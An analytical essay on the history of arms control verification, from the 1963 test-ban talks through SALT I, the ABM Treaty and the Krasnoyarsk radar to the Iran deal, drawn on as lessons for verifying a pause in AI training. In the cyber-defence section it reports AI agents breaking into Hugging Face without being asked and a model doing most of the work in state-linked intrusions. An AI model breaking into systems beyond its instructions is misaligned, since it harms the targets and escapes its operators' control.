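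Each side thought the other had changed its terms. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told him three inspections a year would be enough. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, flatly denied it. The American rule was one inspection for every five events that instruments could not identify, which came to twelve a year on Soviet figures and up to twenty on American ones. Dean had said he could go somewhat below twelve, because of American research on detection, but only to around "eight to ten". He also thought a quota of three would in practice allow only one inspection, because the United States would never dare to use its last one with months of the year remaining, and each use would start a quarrel about the next.

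Suppose that instruments leave 60 events a year unexplained, the figure Dean attributed to Soviet scientists, and that inspectors choose which of them to visit at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single hidden test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Good intelligence about where to look would raise these figures, and a well-hidden test site would lower them. None of the quotas comes close to guaranteeing the discovery of a single test, but a government planning a series would face a serious risk of detection under a quota of seven and a smaller risk under three. There is no technical reason to choose either number. Both were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, a point also made in an article on AI verification in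 War on the Rocks.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would permit no inspections, according to a telegram in the State Department's published records. The envoys replied that their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. The three powers signed a treaty on those terms on 5 August. It left out underground tests because banning them would have required on-site inspections. Both sides moved their testing underground and continued to develop warheads.

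### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous to give

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he refused to let inspectors in because they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had wanted an inspection system partly to put qualified observers inside a closed country.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman develop a general theory of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would see more than whether the state is complying. Two rivals that both arm usually end up no safer than if neither had, so they should be able to agree to save the money. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why they so often fail to agree, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

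In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In each period A either attacks (or starts an arms race) or offers B a settlement of their disputes. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. B will keep its promise if

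δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here G is what B gains if it succeeds in arming, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most A can offer B for complying. The factor δ, just below 1, discounts the future. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. B loses the reward if A catches it, and also if it succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons.

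The faster a rival can arm, the closer the inspection has to be. For example, with the invented values S = 10, G = 20, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, A needs to detect about 4% of unfinished attempts per month if B has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, and about 24% if B has a 20% chance.

So far a deal is always possible, since B can give inspectors more access until τ is high enough. But what the inspectors see may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. Above some level of access, A would do better to use what it has learned than to keep the agreement. B expects this and will not allow that much access. A deal therefore needs a level of access that is high enough to reassure A and low enough to be safe for B. If inspections reveal a lot that A could use in a conflict, no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

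In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that had to conceal Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate one without learning about the other. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had abandoned its programmes, and the US government took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. By contrast, the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because spies and journalists could count battleships. Satellites later let countries count missile silos without inspectors too.

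The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned atmospheric tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests because verifying that ban would have required on-site access, and the two sides could not agree on the terms.

The main rival explanation is domestic politics. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". Officers who believed this would have opposed a ban even if verification had been perfect. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are an obstacle mainly because the trade-off prevents inspections that would satisfy them, and that even people who want superiority should want it cheaply. Some officials did reason this way. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that a ban would preserve an American lead.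 But this argument did not persuade the Chiefs, and the Senate would probably have followed them.

I think the theory explains the form of the 1963 treaty better than the quarrel over numbers.

Khrushchev had already offered two or three visits a year, and Dean had suggested holding most of them in remote earthquake zones. Four more trips to Kamchatka seem unlikely to have revealed a decisive secret. Vaynman herself has since given domestic politics more weight. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by political change inside states can make agreements possible.

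Some sceptics doubt that monitoring is the obstacle. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider vital, and that Washington is reluctant to act on violations even when it finds them. The second point challenges the model, in which detection deters cheating only because it leads to punishment.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

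Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration declined and carried out more than twenty tests over the next eighteen months. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before resuming tests in February 1987.

On 28 May 1986, during the Soviet testing moratorium, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three American seismic stations near the Semipalatinsk test site, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's history of the project. Governments had failed to reach such an agreement. A leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the purpose was to convince sceptics that a test ban could be verified (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

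The first station began operating on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes instruments in granite boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from the noise of wind and traffic. Stations this close could record rapid vibrations that die out over longer distances and that help distinguish small explosions from small earthquakes. The team could also measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This mattered because a 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Seismic waves lose less strength under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so the formula used for Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

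The stations could not verify the whole moratorium because they surrounded only one test site, and the Soviet Union had another on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. On 1 August 1986 a tremor occurred near that site, where earthquakes are rare. Recordings from the surrounding region did not settle what it was, but Smith, in *Geosciences*, reports that data from distant stations eventually identified it as an earthquake. Soviet staff operated the Kazakh stations around the clock, while Americans visited from a nearby headquarters, so a host that wanted to cheat would have had chances to interfere. When Soviet tests resumed, the hosts had the instruments switched off during the explosions, so the scientists had to calibrate their stations with chemical explosions in September 1987.

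### The halt since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

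The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. Its plan includes 170 seismic stations, as many as the control posts the Geneva experts proposed in 1958, along with underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. More than 300 of the 337 planned facilities are working. The treaty's organisation says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere, and smaller ones in well-covered regions. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, which was below a kiloton, and a station in Canada later picked up radioactive xenon from the explosion.

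The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections, with no annual quota, but only once it is in force, which it is not yet. The major powers have halted testing for three decades without such inspections, the issue over which the 1963 talks on a comprehensive ban failed. They have managed this largely because seismology improved. They have also had less reason to cheat, since all of them already had working warheads.

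### Weapons research without explosions

The United States has kept learning about its warheads during the halt. Its Stockpile Stewardship Program, set up in the mid-1990s, separately studies the stages that a test would run through in an instant. Engineers set off conventional explosives around a metal that behaves like plutonium and photograph the collapse with powerful X-rays. In tunnels in Nevada, they compress small amounts of real plutonium, too little to sustain a chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams squeeze capsules of fusion fuel, and in December 2022 a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it. Supercomputer models combine the results, and scientists check the models against records of more than a thousand American tests.

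The work was meant to keep old warheads reliable, and it has done so well enough for laboratory directors to certify them every year. But a state can improve a weapon without changing its nuclear components. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated in 2017 that a new fuze, which sets off a submarine-launched warhead at a better height, had roughly tripled the ability of existing American missiles to destroy hardened targets. Russian inspectors with access to every American test site would have found no violation, even though the strategic balance had shifted.

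India refused to sign the treaty in 1996, partly because it let advanced nuclear states keep refining their weapons through laboratory research, which India saw as bad faith. Russia and China mostly built similar programmes, and complained more about America's failure to ratify. China had carried out only 45 tests, so it had much less data than Russia for checking its models. A halt that looks equal can favour whichever country learned the most before it began, and a country that is behind in AI might distrust a pause in training for the same reason.

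### Accusations about very small tests

Plutonium experiments take place in tunnels, and it is nearly impossible to tell from outside whether one stayed just short of a chain reaction or went slightly beyond. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting experiments that set off chain reactions. On 30 October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that these would not be nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin nevertheless asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

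In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of using cavities to muffle such tests. China denied it. Another American official said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of China's test site at Lop Nur. The treaty organisation confirmed that the station had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

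The formula for Semipalatinsk gives a yield of about five tonnes for that magnitude, although it is unreliable for events so small. If a cavity had weakened the signal seventyfold, as one did in an American experiment in 1966, the explosion would have been nearly 400 tonnes. Better instruments have reduced the disputed yields from kilotons to tonnes over sixty years, but this recording could still have come from an earthquake, a trivial blast or a useful weapons test.

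Measurements taken near the experiments could reduce the doubt. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons complex, offered to let foreign observers help develop ways of monitoring the Nevada experiments, and she wanted Russia and China to be similarly open. Radiation detectors near an experiment might show that no chain reaction had occurred without revealing the shape of the plutonium or the timing of the explosives. The host would still have to let a rival bring instruments into a weapons laboratory.

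## The 1972 freeze on missile launchers and the ABM Treaty

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Interim Agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze each country's number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against those missiles. Like a training pause, the Interim Agreement stopped an activity that the other side could hope to observe and left both countries free to improve much else in their arsenals.

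### Counting silos from space

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both sides from starting work on fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and it capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. It was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement. In its analysis for Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those still under construction. The United States could accept the lower number because it had more bombers and more warheads, and the agreement limited neither. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, so the freeze required little change to what it was already doing.

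A missile silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to dig and cannot move, so satellites could photograph new ones long before they were ready. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or impede them through deliberate concealment. But satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and Article IV of the freeze agreement let both sides modernise and replace their missiles.

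The Americans were already doing so. They were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile of this kind carries a small manoeuvring stage that releases its warheads one after another, each on a path to a different target. The Minuteman III carried three, and the State Department's analysis noted that putting it in existing silos was "not prohibited". The Air Force planned to convert 550 silos:

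before: 550 missiles × 1 warhead = 550 warheads

after: 550 missiles × 3 warheads = 1,650 warheads.

The conversion added 1,100 warheads and no launchers. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, compiled by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, lists 1,044 warheads on American land-based missiles in 1969 and 2,144 in 1975, while the number of launchers stayed at 1,054.

Some of this growth came before the freeze. Crews at Minot in North Dakota began removing single-warhead missiles and modifying the silos in 1969, according to Minot Daily News' *On alert for nearly 50 years* (2019). Judging by the yearly totals, about 300 of the new missiles were in place by the end of 1972, so the United States installed 250 missiles with 500 extra warheads while the agreement was in force. The change at sea was larger. American submarines had 656 launch tubes throughout, but their missiles carried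 2,384 warheads at the end of 1972 and 4,832 five years later. Over those five years, the United States fully complied with the agreement while increasing its total missile warheads by 73%, from 4,028 to 6,976.

The extra warheads could also let an attacker destroy more missiles than it used. Suppose each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo and the attacker aims two at each silo, which raises the chance to 96%. With 100 single-warhead missiles, the attacker can target 50 silos and expect to destroy 48. With three warheads on each missile, it can target 150 silos and expect to destroy 144. The early Minuteman III was not accurate enough to do this to hardened silos, but the Air Force improved its guidance and, from December 1979, refitted 300 of the missiles with more powerful warheads.

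American officials saw the freedom to improve their weapons as a reason to sign. Briefing notes from May 1972, which a private website attributes to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972), say the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". According to the notes, the United States had proposed banning MIRV testing and deployment, which it could observe, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but would not accept the inspections this required. Each proposal also suited the side that made it. The Americans had been flight-testing MIRVs since 1968 and the Soviets had yet to begin, so a ban on tests would have preserved an American lead.

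The lead did not last. Norris and colleagues estimate that Soviet land-based missiles carried 1,547 warheads at the end of 1972 and 5,302 at the end of 1981, even though the number of launchers had fallen to 1,398. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Brezhnev telling Kissinger that MIRVs were among the "improvements" both sides had agreed to allow. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like. By the late 1970s many Americans feared that a surprise attack could destroy most of the Minuteman force.

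The two sides also had trouble with definitions. They agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10–15% during modernisation, but widening a cylindrical silo by 15% adds 32% to its volume. They never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and the American delegation unilaterally announced that it would apply the term to anything significantly bigger than the largest existing light missile. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much bigger and carried six warheads, without breaking any rule it had accepted. A government that announced its own definition of a "frontier" model and assumed its rival shared it could be similarly surprised.

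Later negotiators found ways to limit warheads. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested on that type. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors choose missiles and look at their front ends.

### Why a weak defence can be threatening

The ABM Treaty banned any defence covering a whole country. Each side could have two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each.

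The governments agreed to leave their own people exposed because each deterred the other by its ability to retaliate after an attack, and even a modest defence could undermine that ability. Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and country B has 200 interceptors. If A strikes first with all its warheads, B's defence makes little difference. But if B strikes first and destroys 85% of A's warheads, A has only 150 left to retaliate with, fewer than B has interceptors.

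| A's warheads in flight | Arriving with no defence | Arriving if every interceptor works | Arriving if half the interceptors work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (A strikes first) | 1,000 | 800 | 900 |
| 150 (after B's first strike) | 150 | 0 | about 63 |

B's defence could not save it from a full attack, but with perfect interceptors B could strike first and escape retaliation. The interceptors of 1972 were far from perfect, and the outcome in the last column would still deter any sane government. But military planners prepare for the possibility that the other side's equipment works. A could respond by building more missiles, or by planning to launch them as soon as its sensors reported an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

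Washington also had more self-interested motives. According to the briefing notes, Congress would not have paid for the full American system, called Safeguard, "under any circumstances". The treaty was a good deal for Washington because it limited the Soviet defence in exchange for giving up an American one that Congress was unlikely to fund.

The treaty was especially strict about large radars because they take years to build. A country that already had a nationwide radar network could break out of the treaty by mass-producing interceptors. But the United States and the Soviet Union also wanted radars to warn them of an attack, and these have much in common with radars that guide interceptors. They agreed to place new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward, where they would do little to defend the interior. They also promised not to test air-defence missiles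 against ballistic missiles. An outsider could check both rules by observing where radars stood and what missiles did in tests, without knowing what the owner intended.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge, unfinished radar in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), interpreters compared it with Soviet radars whose construction they had watched from the start and concluded that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. Cloud and the long northern nights had probably delayed its discovery.

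The radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and looked north-east across Siberia. If its purpose was early warning, the photographs were enough to prove a violation. But the Soviet government maintained that the radar was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere.

American officials didn't believe this, but they disagreed about what the radar was for. The Pentagon stressed that it could become part of a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials thought it could serve for early warning, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). Satellite interpreters had found a clue in the antennas, which leaned back by 20 degrees, like those at other Soviet early-warning sites. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defence leaned back by 25 degrees, and a new one for guiding interceptors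 by 30, since it would have to follow warheads higher in the sky.

The interpreters were right. A secret CIA report of June 1986 found that the radar would fill a gap in early-warning coverage and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport links. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes the report as accurate. Two former Soviet officials later confirmed its findings in a book that Michael Krepon discusses in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A lawful site in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in terrible weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred the cheaper site and used space tracking as the cover story.

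Soviet officials knew that their explanation for the radar was weak. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. Two months later six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* what they might get in return for giving up the radar. They also had a counter-accusation ready, because the United States was installing modern radars outside its own territory, in Greenland and Britain. The Americans described these as upgrades of old radars that the treaty did not restrict.

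On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum. But the memorandum contains no admission about the radar's purpose, so Katayev's note is the better evidence of what people in Moscow knew. Dismantling of the station began in May 1990.

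American verification barely met Nitze's standard of detecting violations in time to respond. The satellites missed the radar for more than two years but found it about three years before its builders were likely to finish the exterior, and the station never operated. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said Soviet violations had not yet damaged American security. Even so, in 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood. The Soviet Union gained very little militarily from the violation, whereas both countries had multiplied their warheads while keeping to their commitments.

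### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe. They arm in turn, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

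Jervis proposed two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He suggested asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. It also matters whether a state with a given army does better to strike first or to wait. The second variable is whether outsiders can distinguish weapons and policies that protect a state from those that threaten others. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

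| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive arms | The most dangerous case. Even peaceful states have to arm as if they meant to attack | The dilemma remains, but states can often protect themselves without endangering others much |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and an aggressor's purchases give warning. Aggression may still pay | The safest case. States can buy protection that threatens nobody |

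No army can stop a large missile attack, but Jervis argued that the victim's ability to retaliate has the same effect as a strong defence because it makes attacking senseless. An interceptor that protects cities from retaliation therefore helps an attacker. The ABM Treaty preserved the advantage of defence, in Jervis's sense, by restricting missile defences, while the spread of MIRVs weakened that advantage.

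In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance more strictly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the ratio is 3 and the defender spends $100 billion, the attacker needs $300 billion, so a rival with twice the defender's budget cannot succeed. If a new technology lowers the ratio to 1.5, the same rival needs only $150 billion and can succeed. The definition assumes that both sides use their forces as well as possible. It applies to a particular pair of countries, because a sea or a mountain range between them can matter as much as any weapon.

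Critics doubt that anyone can measure in advance whether weapons favor attack or defense. Most European general staffs in 1914 expected attackers to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches gave defenders the advantage. Stephen Biddle has argued that the way armies use their equipment decides battles more than the equipment does. Most weapons can also serve both purposes. A tank, for example, can lead an invasion or a counter-attack. Keir Lieber examined railways, artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) and found little sign that they had made war more or less likely in the way offense-defense theory predicts.

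These objections seriously weaken claims that a whole period favours attack or defence, but they matter less for narrow comparisons. Whichever the twentieth century favoured overall, a silo-based missile with ten accurate warheads was clearly both a better first-strike weapon and a more tempting target than ten missiles with one warhead each. Jervis admitted that most weapons are ambiguous, but he thought some cases, such as fortifications that cannot move, were clear enough to be useful.

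In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes trade secrets and military plans unrelated to the agreement. States can cope with either problem alone, but the two together usually prevent a deal.

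Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which have no civilian use and stand apart from everything else. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions and plan an air campaign, sometimes in the same building. By this reasoning, limits on AI will depend on finding some part of the work that looks different from outside, or on letting inspectors confirm a narrow fact without seeing the rest.

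### Permitted research and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the Moscow summit, and shows how badly a ban can fail when both of Vaynman and Volpe's problems are present. It bans developing, producing or keeping microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, but allows vaccine research, masks, detectors and treatments. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

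Defensive research can require what the treaty bans. To find out whether a vaccine protects against inhaled anthrax, scientists must grow anthrax, turn it into a fine aerosol and expose animals to it. Someone developing a weapon would do much the same. The two projects differ in scale and in what the scientists plan to do with the results, and a large vaccine factory can hide the difference in scale.

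The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and was one of the three countries that kept its official copies. Around the time it signed, it began to expand its weapons programme, and in 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that used its civilian pharmaceutical work as cover. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but several respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and it persisted until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Matthew Meselson, one of those scientists, then led a team that mapped the victims and showed that they had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

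Most of what the West learned about Biopreparat came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work that satellites had not revealed. When British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts said the equipment was for defensive research. The visitors didn't believe this, and they had known what to look for largely because of what Pasechnik had told them.

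The Soviet side was suspicious too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he had believed the United States still had a secret weapons programme until he toured its old facilities. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant for producing harmless bacteria, to learn how an enemy might make biological weapons. The US government considered the projects defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomblet violated the Biological Weapons Convention. That summer the United States had rejected a plan for inspections under the convention, arguing that they would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and commercial secrets.

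Biological arms control is an imperfect guide to AI, because large training runs need far more equipment than a biological weapons programme does. The closest parallel is a pause that exempts post-training for safety, since inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work, as they would in biology.

### Cyber defence, missile defence and drones during a pause

If a country honours a pause and uses its existing models to strengthen its networks, missile defences and drones, the theory has different implications for each.

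The hard part of cyber defence is finding flaws in software, which attackers also need to do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides put more effort into the search, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version of their model, in which a program has ten flaws, shows why. The attacker and defender work equally hard, so each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can break in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

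| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The attacker does best when both sides search moderately, because they find different flaws. If both search only a little, the attacker rarely finds anything, and if both search exhaustively, the defender repairs nearly everything. Defenders do worse with real software, because programmers keep adding flaws and many owners install repairs months late or never. A published repair can also show attackers where to look.

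The available evidence supports the view that AI helps both sides but does not show where on this curve the world now stands. In a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA ended in August 2025, automated systems using language models found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. The hackers broke into only a few, and Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and the company's autumn security exercise found the Brotli flaw.

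Disclosing a software flaw, as OpenAI did with one in Brotli, helps everyone who uses the software, including rivals and foreign governments. If a paused country regularly disclosed the flaws its models found, outsiders could also see that at least part of its cyber work was defensive, although it could keep the most valuable ones secret.

Missile defence is closer to the problem of 1972. AI might help a defence tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors more efficiently. In the earlier example, 150 surviving warheads faced 200 interceptors that worked half the time, and about 63 got through. If better software raised the success rate to 80%, about 22 would get through, but satellite images would still show the same radars and 200 interceptors. Since 2025 the United States has been working on a nationwide missile defence called Golden Dome, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited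 but an AI pause would not restrict.

Drones are harder to classify. In Ukraine they have made it extremely dangerous for either army to gather vehicles in the open, which generally helps whoever is holding ground. But in June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them close to several Russian air bases and damaged or destroyed some of Russia's long-range bombers. A country that relies on a few bases or mobile missile launchers for its nuclear deterrent would have reason to fear a rival that was getting better at such attacks. Many of the parts come from ordinary shops, and a software update can let an operator-controlled drone search for targets by itself.

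Governments might want to add limits on military AI to a pause to prevent such gains. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could verify rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" extent today, and that five years of serious effort would improve this to "limited", whereas rules for data centres could become verifiable in that time. Weapons are harder to check because they move around and no army wants foreigners examining the software in them. A government could therefore be able to verify that its rival had stopped training, but not what the rival was doing with the models it already had.

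### Whether these gains steady a pause or break it

Better defences could make a pause easier to accept. A secretly trained model would take longer to do decisive harm to a country whose networks are hard to penetrate, so the same inspectors would have a better chance of exposing a hidden site in time. Jervis similarly argued that when defence has the advantage in conventional arms, a state can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Strong security also makes it harder to cheat by stealing a rival's model instead of training one.

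The freedom to keep improving weapons can also persuade a government to sign a freeze. Nixon's officials defended the Interim Agreement on this ground. The Soviet Union responded to American MIRVs by building its own rather than withdrawing during the agreement's five-year term, and both countries kept observing the agreement after it expired in October 1977.

That history is less comforting for a pause on AI training. The Soviet Union could match American warheads with its own because the agreement left both sides free to add them. During a pause, a country with weaker models might have no equivalent response to a rival whose existing models were steadily improving its missile defences. It could build more missiles, but the pledge would prevent it from training a better model. The rival's better network security would also make it harder for the country to gather intelligence on whether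 the pause was holding.

So it matters a great deal whether the other side can share or copy an improvement. It can do so with repairs to common software and, mostly, with drones that defend a front line, but not with improvements that threaten its ability to retaliate. If governments wanted to restrain those improvements, they would do better to follow the ABM Treaty and limit things that satellites can count, such as interceptors and large radars, than to regulate the software. This limit would be cruder, because it would miss the improvement from 50% to 80% in the example above, but it would cap how much that improvement was worth.

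Even a generous margin may not reassure a rival for long. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Washington had argued that it needed protection against smaller hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In March 2018 he presented a nuclear-powered torpedo, a new heavy missile and other weapons meant to get past American defences, and said the withdrawal was the reason for building them. At the time the United States had 44 interceptors on its own soil for use against intercontinental missiles, while Russia had well over a thousand warheads on its missiles.

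## Iran's limits on uranium enrichment

In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran deal), Iran promised six powers and the European Union that it would sharply limit one activity, uranium enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. The deal left Iran free to build missiles, equip its army and support armed groups abroad. Iran could even keep testing better enrichment machines. Although international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, the United States left the deal in May 2018.

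### How the limits bought time

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect them in cascades of a hundred or more. The same machines can produce uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, which most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90% that weapons typically use.

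According to EEAS's *Annex I*, the deal's technical annex as published by the EU's diplomatic service, Iran accepted three main limits on enrichment:

- no more than 5,060 enriching centrifuges, all of the old IR-1 type, for 10 years;
- no enrichment above 3.67%, for 15 years;
- no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, for 15 years.

Iran also agreed to keep uranium out of Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years. It agreed to rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium, the other material used in nuclear bombs.

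American negotiators judged these limits by their effect on breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits and used everything it had. Before the deal, US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted to extend it to a year.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium, of which a share f is uranium-235, and turns it into P kilograms of product with share p and T kilograms of waste with share t. The work required is

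work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

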